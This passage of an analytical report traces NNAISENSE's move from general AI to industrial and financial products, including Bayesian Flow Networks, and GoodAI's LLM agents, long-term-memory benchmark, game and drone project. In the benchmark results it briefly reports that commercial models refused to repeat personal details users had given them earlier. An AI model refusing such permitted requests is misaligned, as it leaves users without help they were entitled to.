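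On November 23, 2018, Printed Electronics Now's *SCHOTT Invests in AI Start Up NNAISENSE* used almost the same sentence as the DataCareer profile, about neural networks for "superhuman perception and intelligent automation", but left out the final clause about the goal of general-purpose AI. Startupticker's *AI startup NNAISENSE attracts German technology group as investor* repeated the shorter version that December. Both articles were about an investment by a glass company, so somebody may have shortened the description for that audience. The omission does not prove that the founders had changed their minds, and Schmidhuber was still talking about building an AGI earlier that year.

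The next version is harder to explain as an abbreviation. Capital Riesgo's *NNAISENSE concludes successful Series B investment round*, probably from 2019 or 2020, describes the company as bringing "true AI" to industrial inspection, modelling and process control. In it, Gomez said real-world solutions would drive the company's growth. "True AI" is vague enough to include general AI, but the article mentions only industrial uses.

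By August 6, 2020, Controls, Drives & Automation was reporting that NNAISENSE "was formed in 2014" to build neural networks for industrial inspection, modelling and control. This does not fit the company's 2017 description of itself as an AGI start-up. General-purpose AI now appeared only in the history of IDSIA, and the company focused on custom systems for industrial partners.

The general AI goal had therefore disappeared from these descriptions by late 2018, and an industrial purpose had replaced it by August 2020 at the latest. The work itself changed more gradually. NNAISENSE already had Audi and a financial client in 2016, and it had partners in the steel industry when it still hoped to sell general-purpose AI. But custom projects gave it a different problem to solve, because a glassmaker pays for a model of its own tanks and doesn't benefit if the same network can do unrelated tasks.

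### ARC and "applied AGI"

One product still reflected NNAISENSE's earlier ambition to build AGI. The company launched the Adaptive Rational Core (ARC) as a control system that could reconfigure and manage whole industrial operations without costly downtime. It called ARC the world's first AGI solution, according to Greater Zurich Area. A change in products or supplies can force a factory to stop and reprogram its machines under expert supervision. ARC was meant to save time and labour by learning the new arrangement itself.

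According to a summary of a talk by Steunebrink on the webinar site BigMarker, ARC keeps learning a causal model of its surroundings, or what its actions bring about, and uses it to predict and plan at the same time. It also comes with guarantees about the limits within which it will operate, which people can inspect and the system can use in its own decisions. This resembles the experience-based systems that Steunebrink had worked on at IDSIA more than the networks that parked the Audi. Greater Zurich Area's explanation of ARC is less helpful because it wrongly treats cognitive developmental robotics, in which machines learn in stages somewhat like children, as another name for LSTM.

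The researcher who offered these guarantees had earlier argued against relying on proofs to build self-improving machines. But guaranteeing that a controller will stay within set limits is much easier than proving that every change a self-improving machine makes to its own code is beneficial. His earlier objection still applies in part, since such a guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions about the factory.

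Steunebrink said ARC marked a move away from the narrow AI that dominated industry and "towards applied AGI". There is a reasonable argument for this, since a controller that could switch from one product to another and reuse what it had learned about the plant would be more general than one that had to be retrained for each product. He later defined general intelligence as "work on command", which made this kind of switching the main test.

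However, flexible re-tasking was the last of ARC's five deployment phases, after modelling the process, advising the operators, controlling the process and optimising it. The first four would give a factory a good industrial control system, but ordinary specialised methods could do the same jobs. Only the fifth would test the claim to generality, and even then a system that could handle any task in one factory might be useless outside it.

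The launch announcement named no customer and gave no test results. A convincing test would have been to change a factory's task without warning and compare how long ARC and a newly installed copy took to recover. Without such a test, "applied AGI" describes what Steunebrink hoped ARC would become. The claim that ARC marked a move for industry as a whole is even weaker, because factories would have to have adopted it.

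## Why did NNAISENSE end up inside an asset manager?

On October 2, 2025, ACATIS, a Frankfurt asset manager with about €10 billion under management, announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE. ACATIS also gained exclusive access to NNAISENSE's Large Investing Model (LIM), a generative model of financial markets, and the right to develop it further. NNAISENSE kept its office in Lugano, and Gomez remained chief executive. The announcement did not include the price.

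ACATIS had been a customer for most of NNAISENSE's existence, and it had a good reason to want the model for itself. When many investors trade on the same forecast, their trades move prices until there is little left to gain, whereas two glassmakers can both save fuel by using the same software to run their melting tanks. Hendrik Leber, who runs ACATIS's investments, called LIM "a unique asset" to have in-house.

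It is less clear what NNAISENSE gained. Gomez said that its "fundamental AI research can now be directly applied to portfolio management", but ACATIS had already been using the company's programs for years. The announcement did not discuss NNAISENSE's finances, so it is hard to tell whether the company needed a buyer or simply wanted to join ACATIS. After the sale, NNAISENSE would concentrate on developing LIM exclusively for ACATIS, and the announcement did not mention general AI.

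### A customer from the early years

Leber founded ACATIS with his wife, Claudia Giani-Leber, in 1994. He says in *Dr. Hendrik Leber, Acatis* (Milewski, 2026) that he read about DeepMind and Schmidhuber in 2014, phoned Schmidhuber and visited him. NNAISENSE started that September. In 2025, ACATIS mentioned a partnership of "more than ten years", which must go back almost to NNAISENSE's founding.

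By January 2017, ACATIS, which then managed a little over €3 billion, was using NNAISENSE's programs for financial prediction. startupticker.ch named ACATIS as a customer in a report on NNAISENSE's first venture round. NNAISENSE planned to spend the money from that round on engineers and researchers to meet demand from manufacturing and financial services. Finance was therefore part of its business well before it started to describe itself as a specialist in industrial control.

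ACATIS was also building its own AI systems. Its first programs searched company reports for keywords, and its later deep learning models looked for patterns in balance sheets. ACATIS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a database of 50,000 companies, with more than 1,000 figures and other factors, going back to 1986. In 2017 the firm launched a public fund in which AI alone chose the shares, and by April 2019 it had three, according to Mein Geld (2019).

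One of its AI funds, ACATIS AI Global Equities, dates from June 2017. ACATIS says the fund's AI compares companies in the same sector two at a time, using their annual reports and what their managers tell analysts. The fund's regional and sector weights follow the MSCI World, an index of companies in developed countries.

The Austrian banks that sell these funds publish their returns. BAWAG's *ACATIS AI Global Equities* and easybank's *ACATIS AI US Equities* give the following figures, before any entry charge:

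| Fund | Up to | One year | Three years, per year | Five years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Global Equities | July 6, 2026 | +12.63% | +7.51% | +5.32% |
| AI US Equities | April 8, 2026 | +20.84% | +6.79% | −7.30% |

Over five years, the global fund gained about 30% in total and the US fund lost about 32%. The US fund's figures imply that it lost about 44% in the first two years and then gained about 22% in the next three. The AI's effect can't be separated from the market's without the returns of a comparable index, but losing nearly a third of investors' money over five years is a poor result for an equity fund.

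These returns are weak evidence about NNAISENSE because ACATIS also developed models itself and does not say which company's work led to which decisions. They are even weaker evidence about LIM, a newer system that ACATIS bought to complement its existing ones.

### Bayesian Flow Networks

ACATIS attributes the technology behind LIM to NNAISENSE and Alex Graves, a former DeepMind researcher. Its announcement does not name the technology, but the description fits a method that Graves, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Bayesian Flow Networks*. All four authors, including Gomez, listed NNAISENSE as their affiliation.

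A generative model learns from examples and then produces new ones like them, usually in stages. Most language models write one piece of a word at a time. Diffusion models, which have been especially good at images, start with random noise and gradually remove it, so rough shapes appear before details. Graves and colleagues wanted to generate text from coarse to fine too. But noise changes text abruptly, because a letter either stays the same or becomes a different one. So they refined the probabilities of the letters instead, because a probability can rise smoothly from 1/3 to 0.5 to 0.99 even though there is nothing halfway between A and B.

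They describe the method as an exchange between a sender, who has the data, and a receiver, who has to work out what it is from a series of noisy messages. The receiver holds a separate belief about every value in the data. If the values are numbers, each belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a precision ρ. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a high precision means a narrow curve. Every belief starts with μ = 0 and ρ = 1. Each step then goes as follows:

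1. A neural network takes in all the receiver's beliefs and predicts the data. Its prediction for one value is x̂.
2. The sender adds random noise to the true value, x, and sends the result, y. The precision of the noise is α, so a message with a high α is more accurate.
3. The training program calculates a loss, the cost of sending this message to a receiver who expected x̂. For numbers, the loss is ½α(x − x̂)².
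4. The receiver updates its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

ρ′ = ρ + α

μ′ = (ρμ + αy) / ρ′.

The new mean is an average of the old mean and the message, each weighted by its precision. The new belief is the network's input for the next step.

Suppose that the true value is 0.7 and the network predicts 0.5. The first message has a precision of 3 and happens to be 0.8. The receiver's new precision is 1 + 3 = 4, and its new mean is

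(1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.6.

The standard deviation of the belief has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the second message is 0.65, with a precision of 12, the belief's precision rises to 16 and its mean becomes (4 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.65) / 16, or about 0.64.

The loss at the first step is ½ × 3 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It would have been 0.54 if the network had predicted 0.1. A lower total means that the model can compress the data into a shorter message. Training adjusts only the network, because the updating rule is already the best possible for messages of this kind.

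In this example, the precision goes up four times at each step. Graves and colleagues used a schedule of this kind so that the receiver's uncertainty would fall at a constant rate. Precisions also add up, so the two messages have the same effect as a single message with a precision of 15. This saves a lot of computing. The training program doesn't have to go through every step in order. It can pick a random time t between 0 and 1, generate a belief that the receiver might hold by then, and train the network on that. With infinitely many tiny messages, the loss becomes

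L = average over t of ½α(t)(x − x̂(t))²,

where α(t) is now the rate at which the messages add precision. A network trained in this way can run with any number of steps, and more steps give better results.

The updating rule treats each value separately, so the network has to account for how the values are related. For example, if two shares almost always rise and fall together, a message about the first still leaves the belief about the second unchanged. But the network takes both beliefs as input, so it can learn that if one share has probably risen, the other probably has too.

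When the model generates something new, no sender has the true data, so the model adds noise to its own prediction and uses the result as the message. It then updates its probabilities and predicts again. Different noise leads to different samples.

The samples don't have to follow a bell curve, even though each individual belief does. If every value in the training data were either −1 or 1, the network would start by predicting something near 0. Random noise would soon tip the belief one way, say towards 1. The network would then predict a value closer to 1, and later messages would mostly push the belief further that way. Nearly all of the finished samples would be close to −1 or 1.

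In August 2023, the method gave competitive results on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On text8, which tests letter-by-letter text prediction, it beat all known discrete diffusion models, but Graves and colleagues described a different kind of model, which generates text one piece at a time, as the state of the art for language. They also suspected that their networks would learn faster than diffusion models on large datasets, because the inputs contain less noise, but they had not tested this.

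None of these benchmarks involved financial data. ACATIS has exclusive rights to the market model but not to the method, because Graves and colleagues published their code and trained models.

### From market scenarios to a portfolio

Florian Trifterer, a partner at NNAISENSE, explained LIM at an ACATIS conference in Frankfurt on May 8, 2026. ACATIS (2026), which also calls LIM the "Large Investment Model", says it generates thousands of plausible market scenarios covering many shares and other investments at once. A separate optimisation program then calculates which portfolio has the best return for its risk across those scenarios. ACATIS said in 2025 that the model could use economic statistics, company accounts and less conventional data.

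The scenarios have to cover all the investments together because separate forecasts leave out an important part of the risk. Suppose that two shares each have an equal chance of gaining or losing 10%, and an investor puts half the money in each:

| How the shares move | Chance of losing 10% | Chance of breaking even | Chance of gaining 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 25% |
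| Always in opposite directions | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The forecast for each share is the same in all three rows, but the portfolio ranges from fairly risky to completely safe. With several hundred shares, the relationships are much more complicated. Some shares may move almost independently in normal times and then crash together. NNAISENSE considers ordinary bell curves unsuitable for markets, and a Bayesian Flow Network can in principle learn patterns that those curves miss.

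Leber had tried a simpler version of this idea in ACATIS's early days, when he spent every evening of one summer programming portfolios according to Harry Markowitz's theory, which balances expected return against risk. He gave it up as the basis of the business because customers also wanted an investment idea they could understand, and Warren Buffett's approach of buying good companies at reasonable prices gave them one. LIM returns to optimisation with a much richer model of the risks.

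ACATIS credited LIM with "unparalleled predictive power" when it announced the purchase, but the announcement included no measurements of the model's accuracy. A useful test would be to compare the model's probabilities with later events. If LIM gives many different losses a 5% chance, about one in twenty of them should happen. This is a harder test than generating convincing images of handwritten digits, which stay the same from year to year. Markets change, partly because investors respond to what other investors have learned.

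### The first funds to use the model

ACATIS started using LIM in a public fund in May 2026. The ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF is an exchange-traded fund, which investors can buy and sell like a share. ACATIS designed it for a new type of state-subsidised retirement account that German legislators had approved in March. The fund began trading on May 8 and has an annual cost of 0.70% (Deutsche Börse, 2026).

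The model has a limited role in the fund. According to ACATIS's *Clever vorsorgen* (2026), it chooses from a list of 300 to 350 companies that human fund managers have already checked. It builds a portfolio of about 50, with 0.5% to 5% of the money in each, and ACATIS revises the selection every three months. The industry mix follows the MSCI World, and ACATIS decides how much to invest in each country.

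The fund's goal is to beat the MSCI World. Even if it does, LIM may not be the reason, because the people who drew up the list might have chosen well or ACATIS might have favoured the right countries. Comparing the fund with portfolios of 50 shares picked at random from the same list, under the same rules, would be a better test of LIM, but it would take years. The model makes a new selection every three months, so it will have produced only about three portfolios by the end of 2026.

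ACATIS started the fund with €10 million, about 0.1% of the €8.9 billion it was managing in April 2026. Trackinsight, a fund data site, has since put the fund's assets at €15 million, but its figures may be unreliable because it also lists the annual cost as 0.4%, well below the exchange's figure. At either size, the fund holds very little of the customer money ACATIS manages, even though ACATIS bought the whole company.

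The company had also announced a more demanding use for LIM in October 2025, a market-neutral global equity fund that would buy shares the model predicted would do well and bet against others. If the whole market fell by 10%, the losses on the first group and the gains on the second should roughly cancel out, so the fund would make money only if the shares it bought did better than those it bet against. This would make it a much clearer test of the model, because a rising market could not make up for poor choices.

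A year after the purchase, Leber told Milewski that some of ACATIS's in-house AI work was going more slowly than he would have liked, and that the firm had reached roughly its 48th model. He was more enthusiastic about Lago 2, which had gained 14% in two months, and thought this could be the breakthrough. Lago 1 had needed about nine months to gain as much. But two months is much too short to judge an investment strategy, and the gain is evidence about LIM only if Lago is built on it.

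### Schmidhuber's later role

Leber originally came to NNAISENSE because of Schmidhuber, who later moved from president to chief scientist. According to the European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, his main posts are at IDSIA and at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, where he co-chairs a centre for generative AI.

ACATIS's announcement of the sale names Schmidhuber as the leader of the founding group but mentions no current position for him at the company. Gomez spoke for NNAISENSE. Schmidhuber did not co-write the Bayesian Flow Networks paper, so the research that ACATIS promoted when it bought the company was mainly the work of Graves and the colleagues who had stayed.

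## What did GoodAI do after large language models arrived?

GoodAI stopped designing its own general learning architecture and began building agents on top of large language models, neural networks that other companies had trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. GoodAI used these agents as characters in a video game and later to control drones. It mostly researched how to give the agents long-term memory.

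### Why Rosa changed course

Rosa told Kabát that he had not expected even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to be the right path to AGI. "Then everything changed with the introduction of GPT-3," he said, because the new model could generalise beyond its training data. GoodAI then moved its focus "entirely" to this approach.

GoodAI moved to language models gradually. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but GoodAI was still publishing on its Badger architecture in October 2021, when it released a paper on memetics in Badger. *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents* (Rosa, 2023) dates the start of the language-model work to 2021, while GoodAI's company history lists it under November 2022. The work was well under way by then, since *The Future of AI in Games*, a transcript of a talk by Rosa that GoodAI published in October 2022, already describes game characters that ran on a language model.

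Rosa also had a commercial reason. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he said that GPT systems let the company "switch to commercialization mode, which was my real goal with GoodAI". He wanted to make something useful that he could sell, as well as doing basic research and writing papers. Although he had announced GoodAI as a project to build general AI, he thought the two goals were compatible. GoodAI had spent years looking for an architecture of its own, but he said that if it did reach general AI, it would be thanks to systems "that we didn't invent".

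In GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), Rosa called ChatGPT "just a step before general AI", but said that it could not work completely autonomously or learn from its own mistakes.

### A language model as a game character

To run a character, GoodAI's game wrote a text description of the character's personality, surroundings and recent experiences, and sent it to the language model, which continued the story. Another program then translated the continuation into actions that the game could show. For longer goals, the agent broke its plan into smaller tasks until each one matched an available action, and it revised the plan if a task failed.

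Rosa's favourite example was a scene in which a player tells a woman that her husband has kissed somebody else. The scene had no scripted ending. She might argue with her husband and then chase him with a frying pan, or he could persuade her that the player is lying and she might attack the player instead.

The characters could also get confused. In one demonstration, a player asked a character for her gold ingot. She agreed but threw honey, and when the player corrected her, she picked up the honey and threw it again. Rosa considered the language model's lack of memory a bigger problem. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the game had to fit everything that mattered into the limited text of each request.

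### What an agent with long-term memory stores

That limit is the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a conversation becomes longer than the window, the model can no longer use its oldest parts.

GoodAI's agents therefore kept their conversations, thoughts, plans, actions and skills in a separate database and looked up what they needed. Rosa listed relevance, recency, importance and context as factors in the choice. Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, describe one such agent, LTMAgent1, in more detail:

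1. It cuts the conversation into overlapping chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
2. When a new message arrives, the language model writes several search queries, and the database returns the stored chunks closest to them.
3. The agent expands each of these to at least 96 tokens, so that it has some surrounding text, and lists them in order of time with their dates. They may fill up to half of the model's input.
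4. The model also keeps a scratchpad, a short structured record of facts it expects to need, such as the user's current shopping list.

A simpler version, LTMAgent2, had no scratchpad and did not write its own queries. In the harder of the first two tests, it scored one point less than LTMAgent1 and was much faster and cheaper. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the scratchpad mattered less than they had expected, and that the dates and the ordering might account for most of the agents' performance.

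### Many tasks in one conversation

The GoodAI LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark, which the company released in February 2024, tests whether an agent can use information from much earlier in a conversation. A program plays the user and runs many tasks at once, so messages about one task separate the messages about another. This simplified example has two tasks:

| Tokens since the start | Shopping list | Favourite colour |
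|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add four apples | |
| 20,000 | | It is blue |
| 40,000 | Add two tubes of toothpaste | |
| 60,000 | | It is now green |
| 80,000 | Remove one apple | |
| 100,000 | | Question: which colour? |
| 120,000 | Question: what is on the list? | |

The correct answer to the colour question is green, and the correct answer to the other question is three apples and two tubes of toothpaste. A model with a 100,000-token context window has lost the first message by the last question, so it cannot determine how many apples there were. A memory agent can still retrieve that message, but it also has to find the other two updates and apply them in order. The colour question is much easier because only the latest statement matters.

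After each message, a task sets how many tokens or how much time must pass before its next one. The scheduling program resumes a waiting task if one is ready and otherwise starts a new one. If it can do neither, it fills the gap with trivia questions or moves the clock forward.

In the first version, GoodAI's agents used context windows of about 8,000 tokens. On the harder setting, they scored 13% better than GPT-4 Turbo with a 128,000-token window, at less than 16% of the cost. They were cheaper because a plain model has to process the whole conversation again for every reply. GPT-4 Turbo's conversations fitted into its window, at about 113,000 tokens, but it still missed information spread among other tasks.

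However, this comparison favoured the memory agents. One task was to recall the joke that the user had told a certain amount of time earlier. Unlike the memory agents, the plain models had no timestamps, so they could only guess.

GoodAI revised the test twice that spring. GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024) describes a second version that put all the tasks into a single conversation. Rosa (2024) announced the third version on April 24 in *GoodAI LTM Benchmark v3 Released*. According to GoodAI's *A Standardization Release*, this version gave every type of task the same weight and let users set the memory span, which is the distance between the first relevant message and the question.

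### Did memory agents beat plain models?

*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, gives the fullest results. The tests covered 11 types of task, each run three times. Some tested simple recall. In others, the agent had to work out a route through a fictional town, add a quotation to a particular future reply, or order a meal and object when the waiter brought the wrong dish. The maximum score was 11.

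In this table, the first number in each pair is the plain model's score and the second is the score of the same model with GoodAI's memory system, which used at most about 16,000 tokens of context:

| Model and its own window | Span of 120,000 tokens | Span of 200,000 | Span of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8,000) | 0.2 / 4.7 | 0.2 / 5.6 | 0.2 / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (128,000) | 5.1 / 4.6 | 4.8 / 4.2 | 1.4 / 4.7 |
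| GPT-4 Turbo (128,000) | 5.8 / 5.0 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus (200,000) | 7.4 / 5.7 | 5.1 / 6.4 | 3.4 / 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (1,000,000) | 7.0 / not tested | 7.7 / not tested | 6.1 / not tested |

At 500,000 tokens, memory helped every model that had it. At 120,000 tokens, it helped only Llama, whose context window was far too small. The three models that could hold the whole span did better without it. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues wrote that short-context models with memory did as well as or better than models with longer contexts. That claim is too strong, because Gemini, with no added memory, had the highest score at both of the longer spans. Many of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, since the standard deviations were often around one point. All the experiments together cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours.

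At the shortest span, 2,000 tokens, everything Llama needed was within its window. It had scored 8.2 out of 11 on the tasks one at a time, but it scored only 1.9 out of 10 when the researchers mixed them together. With the memory system it scored 6.9. The memory system probably helped here by giving the model a shorter and cleaner text to work from. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues called this a "focusing" effect.

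Some failures had little to do with memory. Models asked to add a quotation to a later reply often miscounted by one. Commercial models sometimes refused to repeat personal details the user had given them earlier, apparently because of their safety training. An agent could also pass the route-finding task by repeating the directions it had heard, without understanding the town.

Newer tests cover longer periods and more kinds of memory. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) covers learning during the test and selective forgetting, as well as retrieval. Scores depend greatly on the test. *AI Memory Benchmarks*, by Mem0, which sells a memory system, lists four products that scored above 90% on LoCoMo, a 2024 test of very long dialogues. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test,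 Memora, in which conversations extend over weeks or months and facts keep changing. *When Memory Spans Months*, by Genies, which helped develop Memora, reports that the best systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 at remembering information over three months. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to score above zero on multi-step reasoning about changing information. These results suggest that keeping memories up to date was still much harder than retrieving them.

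### AI People

GoodAI intended its game, *AI People*, to be both a product and a place to test agents. Rosa liked games for this because a character's stupid mistake might make the player think the game was broken, but it wouldn't cause a car crash.

The game's two purposes partly conflicted. Rosa told Forbes that the game "detracts a bit" from general AI, because GoodAI had to make the characters overreact to keep players entertained. For example, the wife reaches for the frying pan within a few seconds, probably sooner than a real person would.

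In April 2023 Rosa expected to release the game, *AI People*, that year, but the first public version came out on September 19, 2024. GoodAI's *AI People Alpha Officially Released!* (2024) called it "essentially a proof of concept". Players described a situation, a list of objectives and the characters' personalities in ordinary language, then joined in and talked to the characters. An "AI Director" steered the story. The language models ran on remote servers, so GoodAI charged a subscription of $10 a month. Rosa had estimated two years earlier that each hour of play would cost the company about a dollar, which he considered unreasonable.

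Sessions lasted at most ten minutes, and the game had no goals for players to reach. Because sessions were so short, the characters had little use for long-term memory, the feature GoodAI had researched most. The company planned sessions lasting days to show the benefits of this memory, but it closed the game before releasing them.

GoodAI's *AI People* (2025) announced on April 23, 2025, that players would lose access to the game a week later "for an indefinite period", and offered refunds. The company said it wanted to make the game more engaging and meaningful. GoodAI's *AI People Entered the Closed Phase* (2025) confirmed the closure on April 30, just over seven months after launch, and described the project as "very much alive". GoodAI does not appear to have reopened the game.

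Rosa has since taken the idea to *Space Engineers 2*, his studio's new game. In *Marek's Dev Diary*, Rosa (2026) described an experiment with Stompie, his personal AI agent, which had previously controlled only a small robot. In the game, Stompie followed him, opened doors and moved uranium between containers. Rosa hoped that players would one day have AI companions that remembered them and shared their missions. Several players were delighted, while others asked him to make such characters optional or leave them out. In April 2026, Rosa also reported progress on characters that use a more conventional method, behaviour trees, which are sets of rules that programmers write in advance.

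### From Groundstation to Prometheus

GoodAI had been working on drones since at least June 2023, when the game was still in development. Its first drone product, GoodAI Groundstation, lets one person run several drones without piloting them. The drones can take off and land by themselves, patrol an area, and detect and follow people or vehicles. GoodAI suggested using Groundstation for crime prevention, search and rescue, and wildlife protection. The company reported that South Africa's civil aviation authority approved the software for remote drone operations in December 2024.

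Groundstation needs a person to plan the missions. In August 2023, GoodAI showed a language-model agent learning to use a drone's software commands, and Prometheus later made such an agent the main way of controlling the drone. In *Prometheus*, Rosa (2025) reported that four engineers had built two drones and a prototype charging dock in four months. He wanted a user to be able to say "search the second floor" and have the machines do the rest.

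The language model in Prometheus works with text, so software turns camera images into a written description and sends it to the model with the user's goal. The model returns commands such as take_off(), move_to(x,y,z), rotate(90) or land(). It is too slow to balance a drone in the air, so a separate controller on the drone carries out the commands.

For example, if the drone is hovering one metre above the floor at (0,0,1) and the description mentions an open doorway four metres ahead, the model might reply with move_to(4,0,1). The controller would run the motors and avoid a chair on the way. The drone would then send a description of the next room, and the model would choose the next move. Because the controller handles the flying, the model can take a second or two to respond without causing a crash, but it can still send the drone to the wrong room.

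The drone navigates using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of a place while working out the drone's position on it. The drone therefore does not need GPS, which works poorly indoors.

### What has flown and what is planned

Rosa announced Prometheus under the slogan "No pilot. No GPS. No signal." The first two claims described the prototype fairly well, but "No signal" was still a goal because the language model ran in the cloud. When a reader asked how that could work without a signal, Rosa replied that GoodAI was working on a smaller model that would fit on the drone. GoodAI's product page, *Prometheus*, also opens by describing drones that each carry their own model, but its roadmap leaves this until the third and last phase.

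| Ability | State of the work by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Flying indoors without GPS or a pilot | Flown |
| Finding the dock and recharging | Flown, but GoodAI is still working on reliability |
| Following a language model's commands | Flown, with the model in the cloud |
| Several drones sharing a search | Simulation only |
| A language model on board | Planned |
| Trials with fire brigades and companies | Planned; GoodAI is looking for partners |

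In the most impressive flight that GoodAI has reported, in April 2026, a drone flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again (*Prometheus*, 2026). It built a 3D map and found a safe path by itself, but people guided it "by a few clicks of a mouse". The flight is therefore good evidence for the navigation software, but little evidence about whether a language model could plan the mission. GoodAI did not report how many attempts it made.

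In June, GoodAI announced that the second prototype could explore and scan the inside of a building without a signal. The announcement did not mention a language model, and the onboard model was still on the roadmap, so the ordinary navigation software probably did the exploring.

GoodAI faces competition in the Czech Republic. Týden.cz's *Budoucnost záchranných misí* (2026) reports that a drone from the company Fly4Future and the Czech Technical University in Prague won the search-and-rescue task in a German government agency's contest. The drone takes instructions in ordinary language and flies without GPS.

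Rosa planned to move Prometheus into a new company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and advertised for a founding chief executive to find customers and raise money. The company would first sell complete systems of drones and docks, and might later license its software to other manufacturers. GoodAI describes the technology as dual-use, meaning it suits both civilian and military purposes. In June 2026 the project was still moving "from prototype to real-world pilots", and GoodAI had named no customer. Flights were short, and glass and heavy smoke could interfere with the drones.

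### What survived from the earlier research

Simulation is the clearest link with GoodAI's earlier work. The company once planned to teach agents in a toy world. In April 2026 it scanned its offices with a laser sensor on a drone and used the data to build a simulator where a virtual drone could practise mapping and navigation. Some of the people are the same too, including Jaroslav Vítků, who was first author on the ToyArchitecture paper and now works on Prometheus.

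GoodAI also remained interested in groups of agents. In one scene from the 2022 talk, a player asks a merchant for a sunflower. The merchant sends for a seed, and a farmer plants it, fetches water from a well and brings back the flower. Prometheus is supposed to divide up a building in a similar way. These agents cooperate using abilities that a language model already has, whereas Badger's experts were supposed to discover through training how to communicate and learn together.

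GoodAI continued its work on continual learning mainly by giving agents memory. The language model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent has to store anything new in a database. This can include skills as well as facts, and GoodAI has shown users teaching a Groundstation agent in simulation by giving it instructions. The company says its benchmark shows that agents with memory are better at continual learning than plain GPT-4, but the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can find and combine what it has been told. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues left transfer, the effect of learning one thing on learning another, for future work.

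The 2017 contest's comparison between an experienced agent and a new one would be a suitable test. Researchers could give one language-model agent a full memory and another an empty one, and count how many attempts each needed. The experiment would be much easier now because both agents could already read. Castillo and colleagues planned to return to the contest's tasks, but GoodAI does not seem to have published any results.

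## Did the source of the money decide how far each company moved from its aim?

The source of the money only partly decided how far each company moved from its aim. Rosa's money let GoodAI work on designs for general AI for about eight years before it turned to products. NNAISENSE depended on customers and outside investors, and within six years it was describing itself as an industrial company. But GoodAI then moved about as far from its original research as NNAISENSE had, even though it had no outside investor pushing it to do so.

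### What Rosa's money paid for

Rosa put $10 million from the profits of Keen Software House into GoodAI. That money had run out by April 2023, when he told Forbes that he had added roughly another $2 million to $4 million but had no precise count. Development cost about $2 million a year, according to GoodAI's published translation of the interview.

The calculation below roughly estimates how long $10 million can support a research team. The annual costs are assumptions, not GoodAI's figures, and are meant to include salary, taxes, office space and computing.

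| Assumed cost per researcher | 20 researchers | 30 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a year | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| $70,000 a year | 7.1 years | 4.8 years |
| $100,000 a year | 5 years | 3.3 years |

Rosa had paid $12–14 million over just over nine years, or about $1.3–1.5 million a year. If GoodAI had cost $2 million a year from the start, the total would have been around $18.5 million. The early team's small size probably explains part of the difference. *2015 Year in Review* (Rosa, 2016) reports that GoodAI grew from 10 to 30 researchers during 2015.

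Other income may also explain some of it. GoodAI launched an applied arm, GoodAI Applied, in August 2016. It also took part in two European research projects, iv4XR and VeriDream. GoodAI lists both as ending in October 2022 but doesn't say how much it received from them. In VeriDream, GoodAI and Sorbonne University worked on algorithms to improve the movement of robotic legs, with possible uses in video games.

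Rosa described that project in a 2022 interview with prg.ai, an initiative to strengthen AI in Prague. He also said there that he had wanted GoodAI to pursue general AI from the start and not get distracted by problems irrelevant to it, even if this left the company "completely stuck for the first five years". Robotic legs look like a small distraction of that kind.

Despite the $10 million pledge, GoodAI's main source of money was also unsteady. Rosa told Forbes that the studio's sales rose or fell by 30% depending on how many updates it released. *Space Engineers* had sold five million copies by its tenth anniversary in 2023, but the studio had its own expensive plans. More than 30 programmers were working on its new game engine, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Keen Software House* (2024).

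### The money GoodAI gave away

On August 10, 2020, GoodAI (2020) announced a $300,000 fund for outside researchers working on questions related to Badger, its architecture of identical, communicating experts. Its awards had passed $770,000 in total when it announced a grant to TU Delft in late 2021. GoodAI now says that it awarded $900,000, three times the original amount, and that it is not making new grants.

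This was a significant expense for a small company, equal to more than five months of GoodAI's development costs in 2023 and about 40 times the $22,000 in prizes from the General AI Challenge. Grants were easier for both sides than hiring. Rosa told prg.ai that GoodAI could not realistically hire everyone it wanted to work with, because many researchers were committed to academic careers or other long projects.

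The first grant went to Tomáš Mikolov's group at the Czech Technical University, for research on novelty search. CIIRC CTU's *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov* explains that the group would put agents in virtual mazes and reward them for reaching new places or behaving differently from the rest of the population. The group aimed to find out which features of agents and their environments lead to new behaviour. The TU Delft grant paid for graphics chips that the whole software technology department could use, although GoodAI was mainly interested in Wendelin Böhmer's work on generalisation.

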